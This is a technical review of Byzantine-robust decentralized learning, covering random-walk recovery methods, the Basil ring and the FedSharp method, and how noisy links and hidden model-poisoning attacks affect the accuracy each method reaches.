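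The sum covers all the other walks the node has seen. $L_\ell$ is the time of walk $\ell$'s last visit, and $S(a)$ here is the share of returns that take longer than $a$ steps. If a walk last visited 50 steps ago and 60% of returns take longer than that, it adds 0.6 to the sum. A live walk adds about one half on average and a dead walk's contribution shrinks towards zero, so $\hat\theta$ is roughly half the number of live walks. If $\hat\theta$ falls below a threshold, the node duplicates the visiting walk with probability one divided by the target number of walks.

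In simulations with 100 nodes and a target of ten walks, DECAFORK recovered from two sudden losses of several walks. When walks also kept failing at random, it no longer reached its target, but an extended version stayed near it. The extended version can also end surplus walks, so it can react faster to losses without flooding the network. Both versions need a failure-free start long enough for every walk to visit every node at least once.

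AVERAGE CROSSING, the 2025 method of Chen and colleagues, needs much less bookkeeping because each node stores only the time of the last visit by any walk. If the next walk arrives after a gap longer than a set threshold, the node duplicates that walk with some probability. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of walks stays bounded whatever the threshold. In their simulations, however, all walks died out if the threshold was too high, and the risk dropped sharply below a critical value. They proved such a transition only for a simplified version of the method on an almost fully connected network.

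Both methods copy a walk that has just arrived, so training ends permanently once the last walk is gone.

### Creating walks from a stored copy

CREATE-IF-LATE, which Chen and colleagues published in 2026, removes this weakness. Each node stores the model from the last walk that visited it. If no walk arrives for longer than the threshold $A$, the node starts a new one from its stored copy with probability $q$. All walks may disappear for a while, but never permanently. In simulations with 100 nodes, training resumed even with ten Pac-Man nodes.

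The proofs again bound the number of walks. On a network of $N$ nodes that are all linked to each other, starting with $z_0$ walks, the expected number at any time is at most

$$\max\left\{z_0,\; \frac{qN^2}{\zeta}\right\}$$

This bound is very loose. For $N = 100$ and $q = \zeta = 1$ it allows 10,000 walks, but the highest average in the simulations was about 205. Setting $q = 1/N^2$ kept the average at about one.

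Fewer walks mean less traffic but more idle time. Chen and colleagues show that the share of time in which the model is being trained is, in the long run, at least

$$\frac{N/\zeta}{N/\zeta + A - 1 + 1/q}$$

With $N = 100$ and $q = \zeta = 1$, the guaranteed share is 91% for a threshold of 10 and 22% for a threshold of 350. With $q = 1/N^2$, it falls to about 1% (author's calculations). The true share may be much higher, because the proof uses only one walk.

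If all thresholds are equal, the node that has waited longest since its last visit is the first to reach the threshold after a complete loss. The new walk starts from that node's stored copy, which is the oldest, and training loses the steps taken since that visit.

The walks also converge to a slightly different model than they would without the attack. If the Pac-Man node ends every walk that reaches it, no walk trains on its data, and the walks converge to the best model for the other nodes. The difference matters little if all nodes hold similar data. On handwritten digits with IID data, the final accuracy was about 97% to 98% on all four networks, roughly the same as without an attacker.

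### Why a ring with S copies loses fewer models

Chen and colleagues' warning about fixed redundancy applies to methods that use a fixed number of walks. Basil instead makes $S$ new copies of the model at every turn, so a silent node usually wastes only its own turn.

| Method | When a node makes copies | If every moving copy is lost |
|---|---|---|
| DECAFORK | A walk arrives and the node estimates that too few are left | Training ends |
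| AVERAGE CROSSING | A walk arrives after a long gap | Training ends |
| CREATE-IF-LATE | No walk has arrived for a long time | A node restarts from its stored copy |
| Ring with $S$ copies | At every turn | Successors use earlier models, unless $S$ silent nodes are consecutive |

Nodes on a ring can also detect a Pac-Man node. The order is fixed, so its successors know when its model is due and can move on after a time limit. In a random walk, a node can't know when the next model should arrive.

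In exchange, the ring needs $S$ transmissions per training step, while a walk needs only one. Ten walks cause as much traffic as one ring with $S = 10$ and train ten models at once, but these models never merge. A ring also requires every node to know the full order and to reach nodes far along it. The walks need only links between neighbours, which may be all that a network of sensors or radios has.

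The walk methods don't protect against corrupted models. If a Byzantine node returned a corrupted model instead of ending the walk, later nodes would train it, store it and use it to start new walks. With CREATE-IF-LATE, a node could apply Basil's test by comparing each arriving model with its stored copy and passing on the one with the lower loss (author's suggestion).

### How noise builds up along a ring

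So far, a model has either arrived intact or not at all. Sinha and colleagues consider analog radio links, on which every parameter arrives slightly changed. If node $j$ sends $x_j$, node $i$ receives

$$\tilde{x}_{i,j} = x_j + n_{i,j}$$

where the entries of $n_{i,j}$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$.

*Decentralized Federated Learning Over Imperfect Communication Channels* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2024) had already found that communication errors accumulate if nodes average their models too often between training steps. On a sequential ring, each node starts from a model that contains noise from earlier links, and only training can remove that noise.

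Sinha and colleagues give a formula for the level at which the noise settles, which follows from a short argument. Take one parameter near its best value, and let $v$ be the variance of its deviation caused by noise. The next node averages $q$ received models. If these models share the same old noise, the average still contains all of it, plus fresh link noise with variance $\sigma^2/q$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ then multiplies the deviation by $1 - \eta h$, where $h$ is the curvature of the loss. The new variance is

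$$v' = (1-\eta h)^2\left(v + \frac{\sigma^2}{q}\right)$$

The noise stops growing when $v' = v$. For small $\eta h$, the square is about $1 - 2\eta h$, which gives

$$v^* \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2q\eta h}$$

By the same calculation, each hop between nodes shrinks the variance from earlier noise by a fraction of about $2\eta h$, so a model retains the noise from roughly its last $1/(2\eta h)$ hops.

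Both quantities grow as the learning rate falls. Sinha and colleagues use the same schedule as Elkordy and colleagues, $\eta = 0.03/(1 + 0.03k)$ in round $k$. In round 500 the rate is $0.03/16 = 0.001875$. With $\sigma = 0.01$, $h = 1$ and $q = 1$, the variance settles at $0.0001/0.00375 = 0.0267$, a standard deviation of 0.163. Averaging 33 models reduces the variance to 0.00081 and the standard deviation to 0.028. The next table repeats this calculation for earlier rounds (author's calculations).

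| Round | Hops remembered | Noise per parameter, $q = 1$ | Noise per parameter, $q = 33$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.041 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 67 | 0.082 | 0.014 |
| 500 | 267 | 0.163 | 0.028 |

By round 500, the noise in a model from a ring with $q = 1$ is 16 times the noise of a single link. Noise of 0.163 is larger than any starting weight in the largest layer of the classifier that Elkordy and colleagues trained, where the weights start between about −0.05 and 0.05 (author's calculation from the standard initialization).

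Noisy links thus reverse the usual advantage of a decreasing learning rate, since smaller steps remove less of the noise that each link adds.

### FedSharp: screening, ranking and averaging

In FedSharp, the method of Sinha and colleagues, an active node has 66 stored models when $b = 33$, at least 33 of them from honest nodes. The active node goes through five steps.

**1. Peak screening.** The node computes the median $m$ of the stored models for each parameter and the difference $v_s = \tilde{x}_s - m$ for each sender $s$. It then compares the largest entry of this difference with its typical size:

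$$R_s = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,\max_p |v_{s,p}|}{\lVert v_s \rVert}$$

If the difference is ordinary noise spread over all parameters, $R_s$ is about $\sqrt{2 \ln d}$, or 4.8 for 117,706 parameters. If only one parameter differs, $R_s$ is $\sqrt{d}$, or 343. The node rejects every model with a ratio above $2.5\sqrt{2\ln d}$, which is 12.08 here. A hidden attack that shifts one parameter by 10, on top of link noise of 0.01, has a ratio of about 325 (author's calculation).

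**2. Loss ranking.** The node computes each remaining model's loss on a mini-batch and keeps the $b$ models with the lowest loss. This step removes random vectors, which have a high loss but no obvious peak.

**3. Averaging.** The node averages these 33 models, which reduces the variance of the fresh link noise by a factor of 33. The actual reduction may differ slightly because the ranking already depends on the noise.

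**4. Noise-weighted training.** The node adds a penalty to its loss $\ell$ and minimizes

$$\ell(x) + \lambda_k \lVert \nabla \ell(x) \rVert^2, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{\sigma^2}{2b\,\eta_k h}$$

The penalty favours models whose loss changes little when noise shifts the parameters. Its weight equals the noise level $v^*$ for $q = b$, so it grows as the learning rate falls.

**5. Proximal training.** The node takes five gradient steps with a further penalty, $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2$, which pulls the model back towards the average $\bar{x}$ from step 3. This limits how far a node with unusual data can move the model towards its own classes. The node then sends the updated model to its next 66 successors.

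Some attacks can pass the screen. An attacker that shifts $k$ parameters by the same amount gets a ratio of at most $\sqrt{d/k}$. When $k = 807$, or 0.7% of the classifier's parameters, the ratio stays below the limit however large the shift is, so only the loss ranking can stop such a model. The attack by Baruch and colleagues, which shifts every parameter slightly, also passes (author's calculations). Sinha and colleagues tested only the Gaussian attack and the hidden attack on a single parameter.

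The median is also unsafe in the worst case. If all 33 attackers are among a node's 66 predecessors and send the same huge value, the median is the mean of one honest value and one false one, which is far from all the honest models. Sinha and colleagues note that storing $2b + 1$ models would guarantee an honest majority. When positions are random, only 22 of the 66 models are false on average, so the worst case hardly ever occurs.

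### The retest of Basil

Sinha and colleagues ran FedSharp and Basil for 500 rounds on a ring of 100 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine, with link noise of $\sigma = 0.01$. They used both IID and moderately non-IID data. The table gives the range of final accuracy over both kinds of data and both attacks.

| Dataset | FedSharp | Basil |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5–94.9% | 29.4–38.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.8–48.8% | 10.0–30.5% |

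Under the Gaussian attack, Basil's accuracy rose, then fell. On CIFAR-10 it ended at 10%, the accuracy of guessing. Basil rejected all the Byzantine nodes' models, but noise ruined the honest models it selected. Its accuracy fell in much the same way without any attackers.

The larger drop on CIFAR-10 fits the formula. Noise of variance $v^*$ in one parameter raises the loss by about $h v^*/2 = \sigma^2/(4q\eta)$, which doesn't depend on the curvature. The total increase therefore grows with the number of parameters (author's derivation), and the CIFAR-10 classifier has more parameters than the MNIST classifier.

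Sharing data before training barely improved Basil's accuracy on non-IID MNIST under the Gaussian attack. Basil reached 35.0% without shared data and 35.1% with it, compared with 93.5% for FedSharp. Shared images make the loss test fairer, but they don't remove noise from the models.

### Why false models near the mean win the loss test

Basil did better on CIFAR-10 under the hidden attack than under the Gaussian attack, although the hidden attack is meant to be harder to detect. A hidden attacker builds its model from the mean of the honest models, which is less noisy than any single honest model because averaging cancels part of the accumulated noise. In round 21, when the attack starts, the mean of 67 honest models contains about 30% less noise variance than one of them, if each model builds on the one before (author's calculation). The attacker's single shift often hardly changes the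 loss, so Basil frequently picked the false model, which filtered out some of the noise.

The loss test has this weakness even without noisy links. Honest models differ because of mini-batch noise, and their mean can be better than any one of them. An attacker that knows all the models can build its own model from their mean, hide a change in it, and still have it chosen.

Under the hidden attack, FedSharp with noisy links was more accurate than Basil without link noise on MNIST, with both IID and non-IID data, and on CIFAR-10 with IID data. Under the Gaussian attack on MNIST, FedSharp with noisy links was at most 1.3 percentage points behind noise-free Basil. Elkordy and colleagues had concluded that Basil is robust to the hidden attack because it judges models by performance, but Sinha and colleagues conclude that it inherits the shifts hidden in the false models. FedSharp's screen kept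 the attackers' share of the average at about 2%.

Basil's original claim therefore needs a qualification, because its loss test did not reliably reject the false models, although noise-free Basil still learned under the hidden attack. It is uncertain how much accuracy Basil lost as a result, because FedSharp differs from Basil in more than how it screens models.

### An uneven comparison

FedSharp used far more storage, communication and computation than Basil in these tests. Each node stored and tested 66 models instead of ten, and sent 6.6 times as much data. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, that is about 249 megabits per node per round, compared with 38 for Basil (author's calculation). FedSharp also took five gradient steps per turn instead of one, and each step needs more computation because the gradient of the noise penalty requires a second pass through the network.

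The extra steps also reduce the noise, because five steps shrink the old noise about five times as much per hop as one step. The formula for $v^*$ leaves this out. With five steps, Basil's noise in round 500 would fall from 0.163 to about 0.073. If Basil also kept its learning rate at 0.03, the noise would be about 0.018, less than the 0.028 that the formula gives for FedSharp (author's calculations). A constant rate would leave more mini-batch noise, so it might not give the best model, but it would be easy to test. Elkordy and colleagues chose the falling rate for links without noise.

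Sinha and colleagues compare only the complete method with Basil, so the contribution of each part is unknown. The two penalties probably add little at the chosen settings. In round 500, the noise penalty changes the gradient by about 0.2% in a direction with curvature 1, and by more in directions with higher curvature. If the gradient stays the same over the five steps, the penalty that pulls towards the average shortens the total movement by about 6% in the first round and 0.4% in the last (author's calculations). Most of the gain presumably comes from the screen, the averaging and the extra steps.

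All results come from single runs, so small differences are unreliable. For example, on non-IID CIFAR-10 under the hidden attack, FedSharp reaches 33.0% and Basil with shared data 31.6%, a gap that Sinha and colleagues say doesn't establish a significant improvement. The gaps of more than 50 percentage points on MNIST are too large to be chance.

Noise depends on the type of link. Elkordy and colleagues designed Basil for nodes that communicate over the internet, where error checks and retransmissions deliver a model exactly or not at all. Such a ring would therefore avoid the collapse in the retest, but it would still be vulnerable to models near the mean. On analog links, nodes may do better to exchange gradients instead of parameters. *On the Convergence of Decentralized Federated Learning Under Imperfect Information Sharing* (2023) reports that this makes gossip more robust to link noise.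 On Basil's ring, a node that received only a gradient would also need the exact model at which it was computed.
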